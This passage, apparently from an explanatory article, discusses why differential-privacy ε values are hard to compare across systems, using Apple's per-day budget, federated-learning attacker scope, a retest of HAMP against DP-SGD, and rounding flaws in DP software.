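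But two values of ε are comparable only if they cover the same thing. Apple advertised ε = 1 for its first system with differential privacy, according to Cyffers, but allowed a total of 16 per person per day. Simply adding the daily totals gives 112 after a week. The assumed attacker matters as well. Suppose 10,000 phones train a model together, and each adds enough noise to its messages for ε = 10 against the central server. Against someone who sees only the released models, the same noise gives an ε of about 10/√10,000 = 0.1. Researchers could report either number for the same system. Cyffers concludes that the scope of ε and its order of magnitude matter more than its exact value, so a defence with ε = 3 should not rank above one with ε = 4 for that reason alone.

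Comparing only formal guarantees would also have hidden the main result of the retest by Aerni and colleagues, which was that HAMP leaked about ten times as much under attack as DP-SGD at similar accuracy. HAMP has no formal guarantee, and DP-SGD's guarantee at that accuracy was too weak to be meaningful, so the two would have looked equally unprotected.

Attacks also test whether a program provides the guarantee proved for its algorithm. The mathematics of differential privacy assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and researchers have found attacks on differentially private software that exploit the rounding.
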